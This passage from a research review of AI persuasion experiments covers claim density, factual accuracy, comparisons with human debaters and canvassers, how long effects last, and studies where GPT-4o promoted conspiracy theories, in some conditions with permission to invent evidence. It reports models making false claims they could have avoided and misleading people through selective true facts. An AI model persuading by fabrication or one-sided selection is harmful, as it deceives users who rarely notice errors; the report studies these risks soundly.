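The facts prompt raised the average effect by 27%, from 8.34 to 10.60 points. Deep canvassing, a technique in which human canvassers first draw out the listener's views, did worse than no strategy when the models tried it. The models may have used it badly, or people may not feel that an AI is listening, so the result is weak evidence about human canvassers.

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in one conversation. "The health service employs over a million people" would count, while "We should value our nurses" would not. GPT-4o counted the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

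Prompts that led to more claims tended to be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a line through the averages for each prompt and found that each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts its interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99), so the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

They compared prompts instead of individual conversations because a participant who is already interested may ask more questions and so hear more facts, which would make facts look more persuasive than they are. Randomly assigning prompts removes this problem. However, a facts prompt also changes the tone of a conversation, what the model leaves out and how expert it sounds, and any of these could persuade people. The 0.30 points therefore don't measure the effect of adding one claim. To measure that, an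 experimenter has to change only the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to this in their 2026 experiments, when they slowed an AI down to human speed.

Other results from the study also suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. The debating prompt and the prompt about other people's agreement produced almost equally many claims in the third study, but their effects differed by about two points. The facts prompt produced 17.5 more claims than the basic one. At 0.30 points per claim, its effect should have been 5.2 points larger, but it was only 2.8 points larger. Extra claims may matter less once there are many of them.

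The reward model's gain is even harder to explain by the number of claims. It increased the number of claims in the open models' conversations by 1.15, which would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. It must mostly have picked replies that were more convincing for other reasons, such as better-chosen facts.

In a broader analysis, the researchers used a statistical model to predict the average number of claims for each combination of model, training, prompt and personalization. These predictions accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between the combinations, and 75% among commercial models. Claim density is the best single predictor they found, but these percentages only measure correlation.

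### Accuracy

A second version of GPT-4o, which could search the web, checked all 466,769 claims and rated each from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% met this standard. On the sample of 198 messages, the ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. All of these messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so this comparison did not cover the models that made the most mistakes.

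The facts prompt lowered accuracy in the most persuasive models.

| Model | Accurate claims, facts prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

The figures for GPT-4.5 differed by more than ten points between two studies a few weeks apart, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

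These percentages understate how many false claims people heard. Under the facts prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, roughly 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate. Under other prompts it made fewer than 10 claims, about two of them inaccurate. People therefore heard about twice as many true claims under the facts prompt, and about five times as many false ones.

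The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model may run out of reliable facts. For example, a model arguing for a new railway may have only five good statistics to draw on. If it is prompted to give twenty, it has to use weaker ones or make some up. This would explain why accuracy fell as claim density rose, without implying that false claims persuade better than true ones.

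In part of the second study, the researchers tested whether false claims make a model more persuasive by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than under the ordinary facts prompt, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.157). But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points. Across all conditions, a higher number of inaccurate claims did not go with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A stronger test would limit one group's model to accurate claims.

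The effect of persuasion training on accuracy depended on the method. Using the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in the open models by 2.22 percentage points, while fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised that share by 4.89 points and left persuasion about the same. GPT-3.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released more than two years later.

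### Two versions of GPT-4o

In the third study, some participants talked to OpenAI's 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o and others to the 27 March 2025 version. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two as models of the same size with different post-training. The later version was 3.50 points more persuasive across all conditions. Excluding conversations in which the researchers' reward model chose the replies, the difference was 3.15 points. The later version's share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower.

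The researchers assigned the versions at random, so whatever OpenAI changed did make the model more persuasive. Even the smaller figure is five times what the researchers' reward model added to commercial models, although they built that reward model solely to increase persuasion. A developer's routine updates can therefore affect users' opinions more than a deliberate attempt to persuade them, and the developer will not notice unless it tests for this.

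Hackenburg and colleagues add that the difference exceeds the 3.19 points they would expect from a hundred times more computation. This is true of the 3.50-point figure but not the 3.15-point one. The interval around 3.15 is 2.32 to 3.99, so it is safer to say that the difference is about equal to the gain expected from the extra computation.

Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions. A new version of a commercial model usually combines many changes. OpenAI may have collected different preference data, rewarded longer or more detailed answers, or given the model more training on mathematics and programming. The change that made the model more persuasive may not be the one that made it less accurate. The result resembles that of Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF made answers more convincing without making them more correct, but it does not show that RLHF was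 responsible here. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the two versions have the same underlying model, since its size is an estimate. Judging by its date, the later version came out four weeks before the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew.

The two versions differed most under the facts prompt, which also increased the number of claims much more in the later version than in the earlier. OpenAI's changes may therefore have made the model more likely to produce facts on request, which many users would consider an improvement.

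One pair of versions is not enough to establish how often updates have this effect. Newer models are not always more persuasive. In the second study, GPT-3.5 had about the same effect as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (8.38 and 8.55 points). A developer could learn much more by training the same model with and without one part of the training, such as preference data, and testing both versions on people. Only the developer can do this for a commercial model.

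### Combining the choices, and what remained after a month

Someone who wants to change opinions would combine several of these methods. To estimate the combined effect, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the effect of every combination in their data. They then examined the actual effects in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The prediction for each conversation was based on other parts of the data, which reduces the risk of selecting combinations that did well only by chance.

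In these 500 conversations, the average effect was 15.9 points, and among people who had initially disagreed it was 26.1. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. Of these claims 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. (The preprint gave 29.7% for the most persuasive conversations.)

The researchers contacted participants from the first study again after a month. Some had talked to GPT-4o, and others had only read a 200-word persuasive message it had written.

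| | Effect straight afterwards | Effect a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 points | 3.17 points |
| Message written by GPT-4o | 6.05 points | 3.00 points |

After a month, about 36% of the conversation's effect was left, and 42% was left in a second set of conversations that covered more issues. Hackenburg and colleagues emphasize that conversations are more persuasive than messages, which is clearly true at first, but a month later the advantage had almost disappeared. The estimate for the message is imprecise, with an interval of 1.51 to 4.50 points, so a real difference in either direction is still possible.

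The first study involved no persuasion training, so the follow-up cannot show whether the gains from the reward model last. If they fade as the advantage of conversation did, the methods in this study would matter most shortly before a vote. AISI also notes that the most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and that people may not choose to have them without being paid.

### Tests on newer models

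Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same facts prompt on newer models. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people, in August and November 2025. The topics were raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and lower college fees for illegal immigrants.

Their main measure was the share of people who took the model's side after the conversation, compared with a control group. A figure of 18.5 in the table means the conversation raised this share by 18.5 percentage points. These figures can't be compared with shifts in the mean on a 0–100 scale.

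| Model | Basic prompt | Facts prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| *November 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Overall, the facts prompt was no better than the basic one. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT, but the evidence for harm is stronger. In August, Claude and Grok gained less than a point, which could easily be due to chance because the standard error of each figure was about 1.2 points. Their gains in November were larger but much less certain. Both GPT models lost several points, and GPT-5 was the most persuasive model under the basic prompt.

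The newer models did follow the prompt. GPT-5.2 rated 4,790 of the conversations on ten persuasion strategies, and those with the facts prompt scored higher on sources, evidence and numbers. But conversations that scored high on evidence did not change opinions more than others did. This conflicts with the idea that claim density drives persuasion in general. The two studies differ in country, models and measure of opinion, among other things. Chen and colleagues covered only two issues, while Hackenburg and colleagues covered 707. Chen and colleagues also rated how prominent the evidence was instead of counting claims.

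The strategy most closely associated with a change of opinion was a call to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition or phone a representative. GPT-5 made such calls unusually often under the basic prompt, which could be why the model did so well. The change of opinion may also lead to the call to action, because a model is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already started to agree. Chen and colleagues did not assign calls to action at random, so they cannot separate these explanations.

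## How models compare with human persuaders

To find out whether models persuade better than people, researchers need human persuaders who try hard. A crowdworker paid a flat fee has little reason to make an effort, so a model that outperforms one may not outperform a motivated campaigner. In recent experiments, researchers have therefore paid people for persuading successfully, and some have recruited professionals.

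### Paid laypeople

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. 180 people worked alone, 354 chatted with another participant, and 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that its advice might not help.

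Participants chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Both figures include people who would have picked that answer anyway, so the table compares participants' accuracy with that of people who worked alone.

| Persuader | Change in accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Change in accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
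|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 points | −15.1 points |
| Paid human | +7.8 points | −7.8 points |

People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, which left more room to mislead them than to help them. This may partly explain why quiz takers agreed with Claude 10.3 points more often than with human persuaders when the answer was wrong, but 3.5 points more often when it was right. Even so, they agreed with Claude's wrong answers only 45.7% of the time.

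The results were weaker in a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, which was significantly more persuasive than humans only when it argued for wrong answers. For comparison, Liu and colleagues reused the human persuaders' results from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to face the model or a person.

Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to about four on the tenth. Human persuaders were equally persuasive from start to finish. Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference (59.1% and 60.0%).

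Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount Claude's arguments once they had seen that it was unreliable. People who recognize a wrong answer probably know more in general, but that should have lowered the figure for human persuaders too. Ordinary chatbot users may learn this more slowly, since Claude argued for the wrong answer on about half the quiz questions, and some of those were easy enough for people to notice the error.

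Claude also wrote more than the human persuaders, using about 70 words per question compared with their 14, and it used longer sentences and harder vocabulary. To see whether style explained its success, the researchers estimated how much of Claude's lead was associated with each of five features of its language. When they considered all five together, only "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", had a statistically significant association, accounting for 1.4 points of a lead of about eight. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

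The evidence that confident words gave Claude its advantage is weak. Nobody assigned persuaders to use more or fewer maximizers, and DeepSeek used them more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

### Voters in three elections

Many voters care far more about their candidate than people answering a trivia question care about which answer is right. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned voters to chat with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in an election. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100. The table shows the gap between the two groups' ratings after the chats, with and without an instruction telling the model to avoid facts and evidence.

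| Election | Participants | Gap between the groups | Gap without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canada, federal, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland, president, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

When the model avoided facts, its persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. In Poland, a version that did not personalize its arguments was about as persuasive as one that did.

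These figures are not comparable with most others in this report, because neither group was a neutral control. They combine the effects of two models arguing in opposite directions. In the United States, people who talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Kamala Harris than people who talked to the pro-Trump model. Within the pro-Harris group, the share who intended to vote for her rose by only 2.1 points.

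Lin and colleagues did not test human persuaders either, so the available benchmark is campaign advertising. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The models did better than that, even counting only the 2.1-point rise. But an advert takes seconds to watch, while these participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model and, as Nature Asia (2025) reports, knew it would try to persuade them.

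The effects were larger on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Here Lin and colleagues did use a control group for people with strong views. A model moved strong opponents 14.8 points towards legalization and strong supporters 5.6 points away from it. Only 99 strong opponents took part, so the 14.8-point estimate is imprecise (95% interval 6.0 to 23.7).

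### Debaters, tournament winners and canvassers

In the 2026 experiments introduced at the start of this report, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text with either a human or one of several leading models, without being told which. The models used the facts prompt described in the previous section.

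The weakest human group was a representative sample of crowdworkers. To find better ones, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 crowdworkers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals and did about eight hours of paid research. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. All groups except the ordinary crowdworkers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

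| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowdworkers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The figures in the table come from the analysis that pools the first three experiments, in which AI's own effect was about 12.9 points. The 13.9 points given earlier is the average for only the first two.

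Skill and preparation helped, since the debaters were almost twice as persuasive as ordinary crowdworkers, but no group came close to AI, and no individual clearly did. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points. The estimates pull each person's result towards the group average, which guards against overrating people who were merely lucky but could also hide a rare talent. Without that adjustment, three of 318 results were significantly above AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that chance would produce if the humans had been exactly as persuasive as AI.

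AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten proposals. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, although people who already agreed had less room to increase their agreement. The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

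In the second experiment, the researchers tried to help the debaters catch up by bringing 43 of them back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

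### Slowing the AI down

A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added an AI that had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before answering. The table compares this restricted AI with the coached debaters and the unrestricted AI in the same experiment.

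| Persuader | Words per message | Delay per message | Factual claims per conversation | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4 to 5 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | – |

(The paper gives the increase in the debaters' claims after coaching, and the figure in the table follows from it.)

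When the AI was limited to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI used the same models and strategy, so it should have been just as good at choosing and phrasing arguments. If eloquence had mainly explained the AI's advantage, some of its lead should have remained in short messages. Conversations with the restricted AI also lasted as many turns, so the lead did not disappear because people lost patience.

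Participants' ratings support this explanation. The restriction lowered their ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points out of 100. It lowered their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

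The experiment restricted length and speed together, and the number of claims fell with them, so it cannot show which of the three matters most. A long, instant reply may persuade because it contains many facts, or because the reader has less time to think of objections. Short messages also leave less room to develop an argument, which could make the AI less eloquent as well as less informative.

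The number of claims does not fully explain the results either. The AI lost 4.2 points when its claims fell from 37 to 12. The coached debaters made fewer than half as many claims as the restricted AI, so on the same logarithmic scale they should have been three to four points behind it, but they tied. Either the debaters made up the difference in some other way, or the relationship between claims and persuasion differs between humans and AI. In a regression that included the restricted AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at equal numbers of claims, though this difference may be due to chance (p = 0.07).

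Even if the number of claims matters, it is unclear why. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular person. People might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each claim. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving some people many claims on one point and others the same number spread over many points.

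The results do not support the earlier explanation that AI persuades better than people because it uses more confident language. The AI here used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, and accounting for these words did not reduce its lead. The two studies' results may differ because a quiz answer needs only a few lines of argument, while these policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

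### Inaccurate claims went unnoticed

After each conversation, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues compared these ratings with an automatic fact-check. Participants' suspicion had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

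The question about lying may have missed some doubts, because a participant who thought her partner was honestly mistaken could have answered no. But participants would probably have felt they learned less if they had noticed many errors. Their impressions were therefore almost no guide to accuracy. In the quiz, people could become wary of Claude because they already knew some of the answers, but few people know enough about a topic like prison reform to catch a wrong figure among 37 claims.

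### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to do something, such as vote, sign or pay. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the United Kingdom. Participants talked to a model for about seven minutes and could then sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a control group, the model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

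The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. The facts prompt was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Its signature gain was 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies.

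Two correlations near zero do not prove that the effects are unrelated. With 15 combinations, a correlation of 0.05 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The correlations also compare methods, so they do not show whether individuals who changed their minds were more likely to sign. The result for the facts prompt is firmer because it held in both experiments. In the first, this prompt had nearly three times the effect of other prompts on support for the petition (0.20 versus 0.07 standard deviations), but about the same effect on signing.

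One reason may be that the two effects occur in different people. The model changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but gained signatures mainly among those who did. Lin and colleagues found something similar in the United States, where talking to a model that backed their candidate made people say they were more likely to vote. They found no reliable effect of this kind in Canada.

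AI's advantage in changing opinions might therefore not carry over to actions, especially if it depends on large amounts of information. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by having 18 of the canvassing firm's canvassers compete with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers knew the cause well, as the firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity.

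| Persuader | Extra donation compared with the control group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 pence | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 pence | 1.5 to 11.6 |

The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the estimate of the canvassers' effect is imprecise, but the difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) is well established. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

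The researchers did not slow the AI down in this experiment, so it is unknown whether volume explains its success here too. They prompted it to give facts about what a donation achieves, which had been useful in the petition experiments. Participants also thought the AI had done more than the canvassers to help them plan a donation and to stir their emotions. But they rated it higher on all 14 such questions, perhaps only because people who felt convinced gave high marks for everything.

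### How long the effects last

In the follow-up mentioned at the start of this report, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in September 2026, and 2,782 people rated their opinions on policy again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still detectable.

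Earlier studies followed participants for shorter periods. According to Vargiu and Nai, about a third of the effect remained after a month in the US election experiment. In the 2025 policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% remained after a month. About 14% remained in the longest follow-up. The studies differ in topics and models, but together they suggest that most of the change disappears within weeks and a small part lasts for months.

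In the long follow-up, the AI's effect also kept at least as large a share of its initial size as the human persuaders' effect did. This is evidence against the idea that a flood of facts produces only a shallow change. Psychologists have found that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, so the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' if people had accepted its claims only because they had no time to question them.

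Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later. Those who had talked once to the AI or to a canvasser no longer gave detectably more than the control group.

### Limits of the comparison

As in the earlier experiments, the participants had volunteered for paid surveys. People who would refuse a 14-minute conversation about policy may respond to one differently.

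Every conversation took place in writing, where a model's speed helps most. Canvassers who are used to speaking with people could not use their voice or face, or see and hear how the other person was reacting. A model's advantage might shrink in speech, where it could not deliver 300 words in a second. But earlier research found political videos only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text, so the human persuaders may not have lost much by writing. The software also stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. This kept them from using AI, but a campaign worker with a file of ready answers could respond faster than they did.

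The human persuaders in these experiments were strangers to their listeners, so none of the experiments tested whether AI can out-persuade someone the listener already trusts. Outside experiments, people often discuss politics with friends or relatives and take medical advice from a doctor they have known for years.

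## Whether false claims persuade as well as true ones

Participants in the experiments with debaters and canvassers rarely noticed inaccurate claims, so a model may be able to persuade people without telling the truth. Truth may still help, because strong arguments move people more than weak ones and a true position usually has more and better evidence behind it. If a model can assemble the best case for either side in seconds, the true side should win more often.

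A listener can't easily check a statistic during a conversation, and an invented one may sound as convincing as a real one. A model that is free to lie can use every argument an honest model has and make up others. Honesty would then make a model more persuasive only if listeners could spot the inventions.

A model can argue for a false conclusion with true statements, or for a true one with made-up statistics. To find out whether lying makes a model more persuasive, an experimenter has to vary both the side the model takes and whether it may lie.

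### Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories

Researchers first used chatbots to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* mentions research from 2024 in which AI successfully challenged long-established theories, such as those about UFOs and the Illuminati. David Rand, one of the researchers, says that plenty of material debunking these theories exists and that the model is good at pulling it together. If that were the whole explanation, chatbots should struggle to debunk theories about very recent events.

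In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas reports that the participants were 1,514 American adults who held conspiratorial beliefs about one of these events. One group talked to a chatbot called DebunkBot for at least five rounds, another read a fact sheet with 15 referenced items, and a control group chatted with an AI about cats and dogs.

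DebunkBot asked people for their reasons, offered evidence that addressed them, and said so when nobody yet knew enough to draw a conclusion. It also countered the new theories, so a chatbot does not need decades of published rebuttals to weaken a false belief. But DebunkBot always argued against the theories, so researchers also need a model that argues for them to see whether truth gave it an advantage.

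### The same model on both sides

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared AI arguments for and against conspiracy theories in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept people whose ratings were between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned a model to argue either against the theory, which they call debunking, or for it, which they call bunking. Participants rated their confidence again after the conversation.

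An automatic fact-check classified 91% of the chosen theories as false and only 2% as true, so a model promoting a theory was nearly always promoting a falsehood. In the first two studies, the system prompt explicitly allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and Study 2 used the standard version. Study 3 used the standard version with an instruction to be accurate. In the table, a claim counts as false if the fact-checker, a language model with web search, scored it below 40 out of 100.

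| | Study 1: safeguards removed | Study 2: standard model | Study 3: told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Rise in belief after promotion | 13.6 points | 11.9 points | 4.55 points |
| Fall in belief after debunking | 12.1 points | 12.9 points | 10.98 points |
| False claims when promoting | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when debunking | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

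In the first two studies, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

A modest advantage for the truth is still possible, because these results do not prove that the two effects are exactly equal. In Study 1, the rise was 1.5 points larger than the fall, with a 95% interval from 0.95 points smaller to 4.01 points larger. In Study 2, the rise was about one point smaller, with an interval from 3.59 points smaller to 1.65 points larger.

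The studies also had no control group, so small changes in belief unrelated to the arguments could affect the comparison. Costello and colleagues left one out because people in earlier studies who chatted about an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs. But if thinking about a theory for twenty minutes raised everyone's belief by one point, the arguments in Study 1 would have raised belief by 12.6 points and lowered it by 13.1. Debunking would then have had the slightly larger effect, though both effects would still be large.

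Debunking more often produced very large changes. In Study 1, it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion. Promotion more often produced small changes, perhaps because it persuaded many people that a theory had some merit without fully convincing them. This could mean that true claims are better at changing people's minds completely. But the scale may explain part of the difference. Participants started at 55 on average, so they had more room to fall than to rise. For example, someone who starts at 70 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40.

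All of these participants were undecided at the start, so the studies don't show whether a model could talk a committed sceptic into a conspiracy theory, which is probably harder.

### Limiting the model to accurate claims

A truth constraint is an instruction or trained disposition that limits a model to accurate claims when it argues. In Study 3, Costello and colleagues added one to the system prompt for both promotion and debunking, so the model had to persuade without lying or inventing evidence. Promotion became about two thirds less effective, while debunking remained roughly as effective as before.

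The instruction could work only because GPT-4o could recognize many false claims. The model made about 12 checkable claims relevant to the theory in each conversation. When it promoted a theory, roughly three of these were false in Study 2 and fewer than one was false in Study 3. In Study 2, GPT-4o therefore made false claims that it could have left out, which fits what Jones and Bergen call strategic deception.

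Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not promote the theory. An earlier version of the paper reports that the truth-constrained model tried to promote it in only about 85% of cases. The researchers read 60 of the other conversations and found that the model often began by arguing for the theory, then turned against it as it presented accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

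The earlier version gives an average rise of 4.83 points across all conversations in which the model had instructions to promote a theory. The average among those in which it actually tried must therefore have been about

$$\frac{4.83 + 0.146 \times 14.4}{0.854} \approx 8.1 \text{ points}$$

By this estimate, about half of the drop from Study 2 came from weaker persuasion and half from conversations in which the model failed to argue its side. When the researchers compared only theories that the model was willing to argue both for and against, promotion was still 3.2 points less effective than debunking (p = 0.038). Truth had an advantage here, but a smaller one than the 4.55 and 10.98 points in the table suggest.

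In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, but this hardly changed the model's accuracy, so Study 3 is a better test of whether lying helps persuade people. But an instruction to be truthful can also change a model's tone or make it hedge more, so false claims may not account for the whole difference.

### Misleading people with true statements

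Even the truth-constrained model raised belief in theories that were mostly false. It could do so by selecting facts and leaving out their context. Suppose a model generates an argument that a factory owner burned down his own building. The evidence is that he increased his insurance three months before the fire, the sprinklers were off that night, and a neighbour saw a van outside. All of this is true, but the argument omits that the bank had required the extra insurance, the sprinklers were off for scheduled repairs, and the van belonged to a bakery that delivers there every night.

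Selection can mislead people even when each fact is real evidence. Suppose ten independent facts bear on the case. Three are twice as likely if the owner is guilty as if he is innocent, and the other seven are twice as likely if he is innocent. For someone who starts out thinking that guilt and innocence are equally likely, the odds of guilt after hearing all ten facts are

$$\frac{2^3}{2^7} = \frac{1}{16}$$

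which is a probability of about 6%. After hearing only the three incriminating facts, the odds are 8 to 1, or 89%.

Someone who knew that the model would mention only incriminating facts should be much less impressed by them, because an advocate can find a few such facts in almost any case. But the participants' instructions described the chatbot as an AI assistant, so they had little reason to expect one-sided arguments.

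A fact-checker who checked each statement about the fire separately would rate them all as accurate. To see why they mislead, she would have to know what the model left out and ask what conclusion the statements suggest together. An average accuracy score for the conversation would not help, because it combines the same separate ratings.

In the earlier version of their paper, Costello and colleagues found that promotion can succeed in conversations with high accuracy scores. In the most accurate quarter of each study's promoting conversations, belief still rose by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. However, the researchers did not assign these conversations to be accurate, and some theories have more true facts in their favour than others, which may also make them easier to promote. The figures therefore don't show that accurate claims persuade as well as false ones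 on the same topic.

### Corrections, posts and trust

After participants gave their second rating, the researchers told those who had talked to a promoting model that it might have misled them. A second AI, which had the full transcript, then rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in Study 1 and 15.4 in Study 2, and ended 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant in Study 2 was 49% confident that the government uses chemicals sprayed from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

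False beliefs that a model has just created are therefore easy to correct under these conditions, but people would rarely get such a correction in everyday life. Participants received theirs within minutes, after an admission that the AI had been misleading, and it answered the specific claims they had heard. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because the researchers had told them what was false. The correction in Study 1 did not bring belief down as far as debunking alone, which lowered it by 12.1 points.

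Costello and colleagues also had participants write mock social media posts. Debunking greatly improved these posts, while promotion had little effect, even though it had raised belief. People may be reluctant to risk their reputation on a claim they have only begun to find plausible. If they behave the same way on real networks, false beliefs from chatbots would spread less than the change in belief suggests. But people can act on a belief without posting about it, for example by refusing a vaccine.

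In Study 1, the model that misled people got better ratings than the debunking model. People rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model. They also said that it gave them more new information and was less adversarial, and they considered it no more biased. One reason may be that they had picked theories they already found partly believable, which the misleading model supported and the debunking model disputed.

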